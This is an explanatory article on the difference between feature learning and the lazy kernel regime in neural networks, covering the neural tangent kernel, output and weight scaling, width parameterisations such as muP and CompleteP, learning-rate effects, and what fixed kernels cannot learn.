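# Feature learning versus the kernel regime in neural networks, and how the spectra of learned weights tell them apart

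## What is the difference between learning features and behaving like a fixed kernel?

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. In some networks, training changes how the network represents its inputs, and units that began with random responses come to respond to features of the input that matter for the task. Researchers call this the feature-learning, or rich, regime. In other networks, the weights change so little that the representation stays almost as random as it was at the start, yet the network still fits its training data. It then behaves like a kernel method, an older and much better understood statistical procedure that predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. This is the kernel, or lazy, regime.

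Theorists can solve the kernel regime almost completely, which explains much of the attention it gets. But it leaves out the feature learning that happens in real networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that predictions based on the kernel regime are often too pessimistic about how many examples a network needs. Training error can fall to nearly zero in both regimes, so the evidence that tells them apart has to come from inside the network.

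### A network with one hidden layer

A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function, to each number in the result. One hidden layer is enough to show both regimes. For an input x, a list of d numbers, the network computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\, \sigma\!\left(\frac{w_j \cdot x}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

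Each of the N terms is a neuron, and N is the network's width. Neuron j computes a weighted sum of the inputs with weights $w_j$ and applies σ to get its activation, which contributes to the output with weight $a_j$. Stacking the $w_j$ as rows gives the N × d weight matrix W. Deeper networks feed the activations of one layer into the next.

The weights start as independent random draws, usually from a Gaussian distribution. W0 denotes this starting matrix and ΔW the change that training makes to it. Training uses n examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and a loss that measures the errors, here the average of $\frac{1}{2}(y_i - f(x_i))^2$. Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. θ denotes all the weights together and $\theta_0$ their initial values.

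### How a network can reduce to kernel regression

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the output at a new input x from its similarity to each training input:

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, K(x, x_i), \qquad c = \mathbf{K}^{-1} y,$$

where **K** is the n × n table of scores among the training inputs and y is the list of labels. If the training inputs had nothing in common with one another, and each scored 1 with itself, c would equal y and the prediction would be a plain similarity-weighted sum of labels. The inverse corrects for overlap, so that two near-duplicate examples count about as much as one, and it makes the prediction at every training input equal that input's label. (With noisy labels, people usually add a small multiple of the identity matrix to **K** first, which loosens the fit.) The labels enter only through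 y. The similarity scores are in place before anyone looks at the labels, and nothing in the procedure revises them.

The link to neural networks is a first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the weights but can be very nonlinear in x. The relation holds for any smooth network during the first few steps of training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) uses the term lazy training only for the less expected case where the real network and its linearised copy follow nearly the same path until training stops.

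Suppose that happens. One step of gradient descent then moves the weights along each training example's gradient, in proportion to the current error on that example:

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_0).$$

To see what this does to the prediction at some other input x, take the inner product with the gradient at x:

$$\Delta f(x) = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)\,K(x,x_i), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0).$$

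This K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. Under it, two inputs are similar if a change of weights that raises the output at one also raises it at the other. Every step adds to f(x) a weighted sum of the scores $K(x,x_i)$, so the whole run does too. Training ends when the errors on the training set reach zero, and if **K** is invertible only one set of coefficients achieves that:

$$f(x) = f(x;\theta_0) + \sum_i c_i\,K(x,x_i), \qquad c = \mathbf{K}^{-1}\big(y - f(X;\theta_0)\big),$$

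with $f(X;\theta_0)$ the list of initial predictions on the training inputs. That is kernel regression, applied to whatever the random initial network got wrong.

Under the same equations, the errors split into components along the eigenvectors of **K**, and each component shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. A kernel method therefore learns quickly, and from few examples, the patterns to which its kernel happens to give large eigenvalues, and learns the rest slowly.

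Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the expansion does not break down in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, with the $1/\sqrt{N}$ scaling used above. In this limit, the NTK at initialisation does not depend on the random draw of the weights, and it stays constant throughout training. The limiting kernel depends on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights, but not on the labels. How close a finite network comes to this limit depends on its width, the scale of its output and the learning rate.

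A simpler kernel sits inside the NTK. Freeze W at its random start and train only the output weights $a_j$. The activations then serve as a fixed list of N random functions of the input, known as random features, and training is ordinary linear regression on them. The corresponding kernel is the inner product of activations,

$$K_{\mathrm{CK}}(x,x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{w_j\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right)\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{w_j\cdot x'}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

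which theorists call the conjugate kernel. Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, write the NTK of the one-hidden-layer network as this kernel plus a second term,

$$\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_j a_j^2\,\sigma'\!\left(\tfrac{w_j\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right)\sigma'\!\left(\tfrac{w_j\cdot x'}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

which comes from training W as well. So the hidden layer of a lazy network does contribute to the fit. As Jacot and colleagues point out, each activation changes by an amount that shrinks with width, while the sum of all those tiny changes stays large enough to move the output.

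### What counts as learning a feature

The term "feature learning" had an informal meaning before it had a technical one. *Lecture notes* (2026), a text on Gaussian processes and feature learning, traces it to the observation that neurons in trained networks become selective for input patterns relevant to the task. Simon and colleagues describe the definition as much debated, but find agreement that the hidden activations on a given input must at least change from their initial values.

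A second definition of feature learning uses the kernel. In the rich regime, the NTK, recomputed at the current weights, drifts away from its starting value, and so does the conjugate kernel. A normalised similarity between the kernel before and after training measures this drift, and it equals 1 if the kernel has changed only in overall size.

Neither test asks whether the change has anything to do with the task, and for that one needs kernel-label alignment. A common version is

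$$A = \frac{y^\top \mathbf{K}\, y}{\lVert \mathbf{K}\rVert_F\,\lVert y\rVert^2},$$

where $\lVert \mathbf{K}\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of **K**. A reaches 1 when the score for two inputs is simply the product of their labels, and it is close to 0 when the kernel's large eigenvalues belong to patterns unrelated to the labels. Given how kernel regression learns, high alignment means fast fitting and, when it holds on fresh data as well, good predictions from few examples.

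In a network that learns a task well, the activations and kernels usually shift together and alignment rises, but these changes don't always coincide. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the rich regime as one where they do, with the effective kernel evolving toward the target function.

A network's kernel can change a lot without the network learning anything. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a negligible learning rate and heavy weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights towards zero. The similarity of its last-layer kernel to the initial one fell from 1.0 to 0.20, but its accuracy stayed at 10%, which is chance.

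In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on randomly shuffled ones, which leave nothing to learn that could carry over to new data. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the change in the NTK did not distinguish the two. On an artificial task it did, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed the difference with no corresponding change in test error. They conclude that the usual definitions capture the strength of feature learning, meaning how much the representation changes, but not its quality. They propose measuring quality directly, as the test error of kernel regression with the network's own NTK minus the test error of the trained network.

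Strong feature learning can hurt test performance. In another experiment by Nam and colleagues, the first ten pixels encoded the correct label in each training digit but a random label in each test image. A fully trained four-layer network relied on those ten pixels and did badly on the test. When the researchers trained only the last layer and left the random features in place, the network used the whole image and did better.

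Some theorists build usefulness into the definition of feature learning. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) requires both that the features evolve and that their alignment with the target improves. A method that starts with well-suited features and keeps them does not qualify, because "no features are learned, they are only used." *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) instead defines features so that they evolve during training even in the lazy regime. This is less of a contradiction than it looks, because an infinitely wide lazy network moves collectively while each of its neurons stands still. Reports of "feature learning" therefore need to define the term. The most workable convention is to define the regime by change in the activations and the kernel, and to treat the usefulness of that change as a separate question.

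### A hidden direction to find

On real data, it is hard to check whether a network has found the right features because nobody knows them in advance. In the teacher-student setup, the experimenter labels random inputs with a known function, the teacher, and trains a network, the student, on those labels. The experimenter can then compare what the student learned with the teacher.

Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a student network learns from a teacher with three hidden neurons. Their student has width 200 and takes two-dimensional inputs, so one can plot every weight vector. Their two runs differ only in a constant α that multiplies the student's output. With α = 0.1, the student's weight vectors grow and gather around the directions of the three teacher neurons. With α = 30, they hardly move, though the loss still falls.

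The simplest teacher of all has a single direction. A single-index target is a function

$$f^*(x) = g(\beta\cdot x),$$

where β is a vector of length 1 and g is a function of one variable. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, treat it as the basic case of a larger family in which the label depends on a few such projections. Learning the feature here means estimating β.

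Suppose the inputs have 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates and the label is tanh(β·x), with β pointing along the first axis, so only the first coordinate matters. For a very wide one-hidden-layer network with the ReLU activation, max(z, 0), the NTK has a formula, given by Chizat and colleagues, that depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. All 1,000 coordinates count equally in that angle. Two inputs with the same first coordinate, and therefore the same label, are usually almost at right angles, so the kernel has about the same value for them as for any other random pair, however many labels one collects.

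A network that leaves the kernel regime can do better because its weights adapt to the labels. If each $w_j$ gains a large component along β, the activations depend mainly on β·x, and the conjugate kernel treats inputs with equal β·x as similar. The direction β is easy to estimate from the data. Bruna and Hsu show that for Gaussian inputs the average of label times input, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, points along β on average, with a relative squared error of about d/n. This works whenever g has a nonzero average slope, as tanh does. For g(z) = z² the average slope is zero and the estimate fails, but the matrix $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i(x_i x_i^\top - I)$ still has β as its leading eigenvector once n is a sufficiently large multiple of d.

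A fixed kernel can fit the training labels for such targets and, with enough data, predict new ones, but it needs many examples. When n grows only in proportion to d, kernel regression with the initial kernel learns just the linear part of the target, a known result that Wang and colleagues give as their reason to look beyond the NTK. The linear part makes up much of tanh(β·x), but (β·x)² has no linear part, so the kernel learns nothing of it.

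### Singular values and singular vectors

In a teacher-student experiment one can check the weights against β. Without a known β, one needs a way to ask a weight matrix which directions it favours, and the singular value decomposition provides it. Any matrix W is a sum

$$W = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^\top,$$

in which the input directions $v_k$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions $u_k$, and all have length 1. W turns $v_k$ into $u_k$ and stretches it by the factor $s_k$. These factors are the singular values, and $v_k$ and $u_k$ are the right and left singular vectors. A 2 × 2 matrix that triples the first coordinate and leaves the second alone has singular values 3 and 1, and its singular vectors are the two axes. The squares $s_k^2$ are the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$. The set of singular values, or equally of their squares, is the spectrum of W.

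A network without the nonlinearity shows how the spectrum bears on the kernel. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, study such linear networks, and in them the part of the NTK that comes from training the output layer is simply $x^\top W^\top W x'$. Written out with the decomposition above, it is

$$\sum_k s_k^2\,(v_k\cdot x)(v_k\cdot x').$$

The network compares two inputs along each right singular vector and weights each comparison by the corresponding squared singular value. With a nonlinearity, this description is no longer exact.

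If training turns many neurons towards β, W will stretch β more than it stretches most other directions, so a singular vector close to β should appear with an unusually large singular value. In the kernel regime, ΔW is small, and the singular values should stay close to their values at random initialization. Those values are spread over a broad range, and a learned direction stands out only if its singular value exceeds that range.

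## What decides which of the two regimes a network trains in?

A network stays in the kernel regime if it can fit the data before its weights move far enough to spoil the linear approximation. How far they must move to fit the data depends mostly on settings chosen before training: a constant that multiplies the output, the size of the initial weights, the learning rate, and the rule for changing all of these as the network grows. Chizat and colleagues point out that people often make this choice without noticing.

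### A model with two weights

Take a model with one training example, whose target is 1, and two weights, u and v:

$$f = \alpha\,(uv - u_0 v_0), \qquad u_0 = v_0 = 1.$$

This is a single linear neuron with input weight $u$, output weight $v$ and output scale $\alpha$. Subtracting $u_0v_0$ makes the output start at zero.

Training ends when f = 1, which means uv = 1 + 1/α. The two weights start equal and have equal gradients, so they stay equal and each ends at $\sqrt{1+1/\alpha}$. With a single input, the tangent kernel is a single number, the sum of the squared gradients:

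$$K = \alpha^2 (u^2 + v^2).$$

It starts at 2α² and ends at 2α²(1 + 1/α), so training multiplies it by 1 + 1/α.

At α = 100, the kernel grows by 1 percent and each weight goes from 1 to about 1.005. At α = 0.1, the kernel grows elevenfold and each weight reaches about 3.3. The linear approximation, α(u + v − 2), hits the target when both weights equal 1 + 1/(2α). For α = 100 this gives 1.005, which matches the exact weight to about one part in 100,000. For α = 0.1 it gives 6, but the real model with both weights at 6 would output 3.5 instead of the target of 1.

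A large α therefore makes training lazy because a tiny change in the weights produces the required change in the output. The model's kernel can grow, but with one input there are no different directions to learn, so the model cannot show what a network learns once the linear approximation fails.

### Output scale

Chizat and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general criterion. Consider one small gradient step, and compare the relative drop in the loss with the relative change in the gradients of the output, Df. If the loss drops much faster than Df changes, the network will have fitted the data while Df is still close to its initial value. For the squared loss this happens when

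$$\kappa = \lVert y - f(\theta_0)\rVert\;\frac{\lVert D^2 f(\theta_0)\rVert}{\lVert Df(\theta_0)\rVert^2} \ll 1,$$

where D²f contains the second derivatives and measures how fast Df changes as the weights move. Multiplying the model by α multiplies both derivatives by α, and since the first derivative enters squared, κ falls as 1/α. In the two-weight model κ is exactly 1/(2α), which gives 0.005 at α = 100 and 5 at α = 0.1.

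The argument depends on the initial error staying bounded as α grows. A randomly initialized network's output is rarely zero, and multiplying it by 100 would leave a large error for training to correct. To avoid this, one can subtract the initial output, as above, or make half of the hidden neurons copies of the other half with the signs of their output weights flipped, so that the two halves cancel at the start. The kernel also grows as α², so gradient descent with a fixed learning rate would soon overshoot. Chizat and colleagues divide the loss by α² to compensate.

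With zero initial output and a fixed training time, they prove that the weights move by an amount of order 1/α, and that the final weights of the real and linearised networks differ by only order 1/α². The proof is not specific to neural networks and does not need many parameters. A small κ is sufficient for laziness but not necessary.

They also tried this on VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, with α between 1 and 10 million. To check for laziness, they measured the share of ReLU neurons that were active for the same inputs before and after training. For widened networks at the largest α, this share averaged 100 percent.

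### Width

The network with one hidden layer has a factor $1/\sqrt N$ in front of its sum over neurons, and this factor interacts with α. Put N copies of the two-weight model side by side:

$$f = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (u_j v_j - 1).$$

All the pairs behave identically, so each needs to end at $u_jv_j = 1 + 1/(\alpha\sqrt N)$, and the kernel changes by the same factor. With $\alpha = 1$, the kernel grows by 10 percent at width 100 but only 1 percent at width 10,000, because the required change is split among more neurons. If instead $\alpha = 1/\sqrt N$, the factor is 2 at any width.

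Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, found the same combination, $\alpha\sqrt N$, in real networks. They trained networks with three hidden layers to sort pictures of clothing into two groups, varying α over eleven orders of magnitude at several widths, with 10 to 20 random starts for each setting. At every width, the test error moved from one level to another as α increased, at a value of α that depended on the width. When they rescaled the error of each curve and plotted it against $\alpha\sqrt N$, the curves coincided, so the crossover lies at an α of order $1/\sqrt N$. Once $\alpha\sqrt N$ exceeded about 1,000, the wide networks had the same test error as a network with its tangent kernel frozen at initialisation.

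For one hidden layer, the criterion of Chizat and colleagues gives the same result. They bound the average of κ, up to a constant factor, by $1/\sqrt N + 1/(\alpha\sqrt N)$. Both terms vanish as the network widens if α is fixed, but the second stays constant if α is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$.

So wide networks are lazy only under a particular convention for scaling the output. Keeping α fixed as the width N grows gives the NTK limit of Jacot and colleagues. Making α proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ gives the mean-field limit, in which the weights of individual neurons still change during training and a differential equation describes how their distribution evolves.

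### The size and balance of the initial weights

Large initial weights have much the same effect as a large α. In the two-weight model with α = 1 and both weights starting at s, the kernel changes by the factor 1 + 1/s², so s = 10 matches α = 100. More generally, Chizat and colleagues show that for a network with q layers of weights, ReLU or linear activations and no bias terms, multiplying every initial weight by s is equivalent to multiplying α by $s^q$. As with a large α, the initial output has to stay bounded.

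The balance between layers also matters. With α still equal to 1, let u start at 10 and v at 0. Under gradient descent with very small steps, u changes in proportion to v and v in proportion to u, so u² − v² stays constant. Training must end with uv = 1, so u ends at 10.0005 and v at about 0.1. The kernel grows only from 100 to 100.02, whereas it grows by a factor of 101 if both weights start at 0.1. In the unbalanced case, v changes much more than u, but the kernel depends almost entirely on u.

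Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved the next model up, f = a(w·x), in which w is a vector and so has a direction to learn. With equal learning rates for both layers, its tangent kernel is

$$K(x,x') = a^2\,(x\cdot x') + (w\cdot x)(w\cdot x'),$$

and a² − ‖w‖² stays constant throughout training. (With unequal learning rates the constant quantity is $\eta_w a^2 - \eta_a\lVert w\rVert^2$, so setting a learning rate per layer has the same kind of effect as choosing the initial sizes.) If a starts much larger than w, the first term dominates and hardly changes. The network is lazy, even though w quickly swings round to the target direction. If w starts much larger than a, the second term dominates, and at first the model can fit only the part of the target that lies along the initial w. To fit the rest it has to turn w, and this changes the kernel late in training.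 When a and w are of similar, small size, both terms change from early on.

ReLU networks behave differently from linear ones because the direction of a neuron's input weights determines which inputs activate it. When the first layer's weights change direction quickly, the activation pattern changes, and so does the kernel. Kunin and colleagues demonstrated this with the teacher-student task that Chizat and colleagues had used, keeping the overall scale small. The student's neurons lined up with the teacher's when the output weights started larger than the input weights, but not when the input weights started larger. So an imbalance that makes a linear network lazy can speed up feature learning in a nonlinear one.

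Dominé and colleagues have the fullest exact solutions, for linear networks with two weight matrices, $f(x) = W_2W_1x$. They assume inputs with uncorrelated components of equal variance, and initial weights that satisfy

$$W_2^\top W_2 - W_1W_1^\top = \lambda I.$$

Training preserves this relation, so λ measures the imbalance between the layers throughout. When the initial weights are aligned with the task's singular vectors, the singular values of the product $W_2W_1$ evolve independently. At λ = 0, each follows an S-shaped curve, and the largest rise first. At large positive or negative λ, they all approach their targets exponentially at the same rate, and the tangent kernel stays constant.

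The solutions also give the spectrum of each layer at the end of training. If the target has a singular value s, the corresponding squared singular values are

$$\sqrt{s^2+\lambda^2/4}-\lambda/2 \ \text{ for } W_1, \qquad \sqrt{s^2+\lambda^2/4}+\lambda/2 \ \text{ for } W_2.$$

Suppose the target has singular values 4 and 1. At λ = 0, both layers end with squared singular values of 4 and 1. At λ = 100, those of $W_2$ are 100.16 and 100.01, so it treats the two directions almost alike. Those of $W_1$ are 0.16 and 0.01, a ratio of 16 to 1 instead of the balanced network's 4 to 1, so the task is even more visible in $W_1$ than in the balanced network. Dominé and colleagues call this a semi-structured lazy regime, in which the layer that starts large shows almost no trace of the task and the layer that starts small becomes specific to it. The tangent kernel doesn't move because the small layer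 contributes almost nothing to it. When both layers start with large independent random weights, neither ends up with task structure. A network can therefore have a learned pattern in one weight matrix and still be lazy by the kernel definition.

The regime also depends on the network's shape. If the network narrows from input to output, a large positive λ makes it lazy, while a large negative λ produces a lazy phase followed by a rich one. The same happens in the model of Kunin and colleagues when w starts large. If the network widens towards the output, positive and negative λ swap effects.

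### Learning rate, and time

These solutions assume very small steps. With larger steps the learning rate becomes a control of its own, as Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, worked out. Their simplest model is a linear network of width N with one input, x = 1, and target 0. Write f for its output and K for its tangent kernel, again a single number. Each step of gradient descent changes them by exactly

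$$f_{t+1} = \Big(1-\eta K_t + \frac{\eta^2 f_t^2}{N}\Big) f_t, \qquad K_{t+1} = K_t + \frac{\eta f_t^2}{N}\,(\eta K_t - 4).$$

At large N, the terms with N in the denominator are negligible at first. If η is below $2/K_0$, the factor in front of $f_t$ lies between −1 and 1, so the output converges to the target while the kernel stays nearly constant, which is called lazy training.

If η lies between $2/K_0$ and $4/K_0$, the output grows instead. Take $K_0 = 2$, η = 1.5 and N = 1,000,000, with an initial output of 1. The factor is −2, so the output doubles in size and flips sign at every step. After about ten steps its size is close to $\sqrt N = 1000$, and $f^2/N$ is no longer negligible. By the second equation, K now falls, because ηK is less than 4. Once K is below 2/η, about 1.33 here, the output starts to shrink, and training converges with a kernel much smaller than the initial one.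 Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult phase. If η is above $4/K_0$, the kernel grows along with the output and training diverges.

With many training examples, the largest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix, divided by the number of examples, replaces K. The same three phases appeared in tests on fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained with the squared loss. For ReLU networks, the upper limit was about 12 divided by the initial eigenvalue, instead of 4. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) compares the change at the lower limit to a phase transition that sharpens with width.

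This is consistent with the theorem of Jacot and colleagues, because the catapult takes a number of steps that grows as log N, while the NTK limit sends the width N to infinity at fixed training time. In a practical network log N is small, and the catapult is over within the first hundred steps or so. The catapult takes the network out of the linear regime and shrinks the kernel, but a smaller kernel does not necessarily suit the task better. Even a single large enough step can put a learned direction into the weights.

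The learning rate also has to suit the output scale. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) varies both across a range of models and datasets, and finds that the best learning rate depends on the output scale in a complicated way. At very small α, which the paper calls the ultra-rich regime, the loss typically stays on a long plateau and then drops, sometimes in several stages. The plateau may arise as it does in the two-weight model, where the kernel starts at 0.02 for α = 0.1 and learning is slow until the kernel has grown.

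A network can also change regime during training. Geiger and colleagues found that a network on the feature-learning side behaves linearly for a time proportional to $\alpha\sqrt N$ before its kernel starts to change noticeably. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that the tangent kernels of standard image classifiers changed quickly for about 2,000 steps, then much more slowly within a confined region. This partly fits an earlier hypothesis that networks start rich and finish lazy. However, the second phase was not lazy, because networks switched to purely linearised training partway through generally did better on test data the later the switch, even well after step 2,000. The paper also reports one case with no clear division into phases. Weight decay can act later still, by shrinking the weights until a network that fitted its data long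 ago leaves the kernel regime. This is one explanation of grokking, a long-delayed jump in test accuracy.

### Two ways to widen a network

Anyone who makes a network wider has to decide how the initial weights, the multipliers and the learning rate change with the width N. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) classifies the rules in which each layer's multiplier and initial weight size, and the learning rate, are powers of N. It excludes unstable rules, under which the activations or the output blow up as N grows, and trivial rules, under which the network's function does not change during training in the infinite-width limit.

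For every remaining rule, as N goes to infinity, either the last hidden layer's activations change by an amount that does not vanish, or the network's output follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. Yang and Hu call this the Dynamical Dichotomy. Their proof covers fully connected networks with tanh or a smoothed ReLU, trained for a number of steps that does not grow with width. The restriction on the activation function is necessary because a linear network in which only the first layer trains meets both descriptions. Its activations change by a non-vanishing amount while its output stays linear in the trained weights.

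The NTK parameterisation falls on the kernel side. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, which Yang and Hu introduced, falls on the feature-learning side, and for one hidden layer it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling. This is how the two compare in that case:

| | NTK parameterisation | μP (mean-field form) |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of the sum over neurons | $1/\sqrt N$ | $1/N$ |
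| Learning rate | η | ηN |
| Output at initialisation | order 1 | order $1/\sqrt N$ |
| Change in each activation after a few steps | order $1/\sqrt N$ | order 1 |
| Change in the output after a few steps | order 1 | order 1 |
| Conjugate kernel as N grows | freezes at its initial value | keeps changing |

The entries follow from a short calculation. The gradient for a neuron's input weights contains the factor in front of the sum, so one step under the NTK parameterisation moves each activation by about $1/\sqrt N$. The output adds up N of these coordinated changes, each multiplied by $1/\sqrt N$ again, so it moves by order 1. Under μP the gradient is of order 1/N but the learning rate is N times larger, so each activation moves by order 1, and so does the output, which is an average over neurons. At width 10,000, a typical activation changes by roughly 1 percent under the NTK parameterisation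 and by an amount comparable to its own size under μP.

The two regimes differ in whether the kernel's change during training vanishes as N grows, so a network can be in the feature-learning regime while learning features only weakly. If $\alpha = c/\sqrt N$ in the side-by-side version of the two-weight model, the kernel changes by the factor 1 + 1/c at every width. With c = 100 that is a 1 percent change, which still counts as feature learning because it doesn't vanish. A real network of fixed width is somewhere on a continuum between the regimes, and the theorem describes which regime it moves toward as its width increases.

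Under the standard parameterisation, the default in common software, networks approach the kernel regime as their width N grows. Yang and Hu show that the learning rate must fall as 1/N to keep the output from blowing up, and that at this rate the infinite-width limit is a kernel method. They measured the highest usable learning rate on CIFAR-10 for ReLU networks with two hidden layers. It fell as 1/N under the standard parameterisation and stayed constant under μP. The kernel result concerns only the limit, and networks of ordinary width still learn features under the standard parameterisation.

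*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the dichotomy between feature learning and the kernel regime to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's update. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) shows that μP is the only stable rule in this family to satisfy a certain condition on the largest singular value of each layer's update. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) calculates how μP and the NTK parameterisation affect the largest singular values of the weights in deep linear networks. Under μP, these values leave the random range at similar times and grow at similar rates whatever the width, but under the NTK parameterisation their timing and growth depend strongly on width, so the spectrum of a small network is a poor guide to that of a larger one.

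### Layers that stay lazy

Different layers of one network can be in different regimes. Yang and Hu show that in a deep network with the standard parameterisation, dividing the output by $\sqrt N$ and keeping the learning rate constant makes the last hidden layer learn features, but the first layer still does not. A middle layer's update acts on an activation vector of length N that resembles the one that produced the update, so their inner product contributes a factor of N. The first layer acts on the input, whose length d does not grow, so it lacks that factor and its output changes by only about 1/N. μP corrects this by making the first layer's gradient N times larger. When a network mixes regimes, the layers that are lazy in the theorem's sense always come first, because once one layer's activations change by an amount that does not vanish with width, so do those of every later layer.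 μP is the only stable rule that gives every weight matrix the largest update that width allows.

Depth creates another opening for laziness. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, consist of blocks that each add something to a running vector h:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + L^{-p}\,F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

where $F_\ell$ is block number ℓ and L is the number of blocks. Training is stable at large depth when the exponent p lies between 0.5 and 1. Earlier work had argued that 0.5 works best in practice. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argue for 1, and call the resulting set of rules CompleteP.

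They call a layer lazy with respect to some of the weights below it if, as the network grows, updating those weights changes the layer by the same amount as updating them in a linear approximation would. Their example is a block made of two numbers, $F(h) = W_2W_1h$. For L blocks to move h by a total of order 1, each must contribute about 1/L, and this requires weight changes of size $L^{p-1}$. Updating both weights changes the block's contribution by

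$$L^{-p}\big(W_2\,\Delta W_1 + W_1\,\Delta W_2\big)h \;+\; L^{-p}\,\Delta W_1\,\Delta W_2\,h.$$

The first part is linear in the changes and has size $1/L$, as intended. The second part is nonlinear and has size $L^{p-2}$. The ratio of the second to the first is $L^{p-1}$, which is 1 at every depth when p = 1 and $1/\sqrt L$ when p = 0.5, or roughly a tenth for 100 blocks. Simulating this model, Dey and colleagues found that the p = 0.5 version approached its linear approximation at the rate $1/\sqrt L$, while the standard parameterisation and μP, neither of which has a depth factor, diverged in deep networks. With p = 0.5 the running vector still changes by a finite amount, so the network as a whole learns features, but each block acts almost linearly in its own weights.

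In transformers with 2 to 128 layers, only p = 1 kept the best learning rate and the best initial weight size the same at every depth. Developers can therefore save money by tuning a shallow model and reusing the settings for a deep one. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, CompleteP reached a given loss with 11.8 percent less computation than μP at the best ratio of width to depth, and 34.4 percent less in a network of 179 layers. The p = 0.5 rule needed about 20 and 24 percent more computation than μP in those two cases, respectively.

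Dey and colleagues offer the laziness argument as one possible intuition for why p = 1 works so well. Their experiments change the learning rates along with the block scale, and they attribute CompleteP's advantage over μP in deep models to μP settings that no longer suit the depth. So the evidence that CompleteP works well is stronger than the evidence that it does so because its blocks are less lazy.

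## Do networks in practice leave the kernel regime, and does it help them?

Networks trained with ordinary settings usually leave the kernel regime. Zhou and colleagues showed this in image classifiers, whose tangent kernels changed rapidly early in training. A network that is only just large enough to fit its data cannot stay in the kernel regime. In *Perspective*, a review of how width and output scale shape training, Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020) explain that the weights of such a network have to grow very large before the last examples fit, so the linear approximation fails whatever the value of α.

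It is less clear whether leaving the kernel regime helps. In some theoretical settings, a network that learns features needs thousands of times fewer training examples than a fixed kernel, but in some experiments on real images the fixed kernel performs better.

### What a fixed kernel cannot learn cheaply

In a fully connected network, every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the layer below. When such a network is very wide, its NTK at initialisation is rotation-invariant, meaning that its score for two inputs depends only on their lengths and the angle between them.

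Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved a limit on what networks can learn in the kernel regime. Suppose the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, and the number of examples n lies between $d^k$ and $d^{k+1}$, with a small margin at either end. Kernel regression then learns the best approximation to the target by a polynomial of degree k, and no method based on a rotation-invariant kernel can do better. With k = 1, this is the rule that n proportional to d is enough to learn only the linear part of the target. The theorem holds for each individual target, whereas older bounds concerned the hardest function in some class. It also covers fully connected networks of any depth, so adding layers does not help a network that stays in the kernel regime.

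The powers of d come from the number of independent functions of each degree. In 100 dimensions there are 100 linear functions, about 5,000 quadratic ones and about 170,000 cubic ones. A rotation-invariant kernel gives all functions of the same degree the same eigenvalue, because its value doesn't change when both inputs are rotated together. A cubic function of β·x therefore shares its eigenvalue with about 170,000 others, and learning it with the kernel takes a comparable number of examples.

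Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, simulated a linearised network with d = 20 inputs. Their target depended on a single direction, with 40 percent of its variance in a linear part, 40 percent in a quadratic part and 20 percent in a part of degree four. Even with about d² = 400 examples, the test error stayed well above zero. According to their theory, the model cannot capture the degree-four part with far fewer than d³ = 8,000 examples.

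The model in this simulation fits every noisy training label exactly, yet at most other points it is close to a low-degree polynomial. This happens because the high-degree part of the kernel adds approximately a multiple of the identity matrix to **K**, which has the same effect as ridge regularization.

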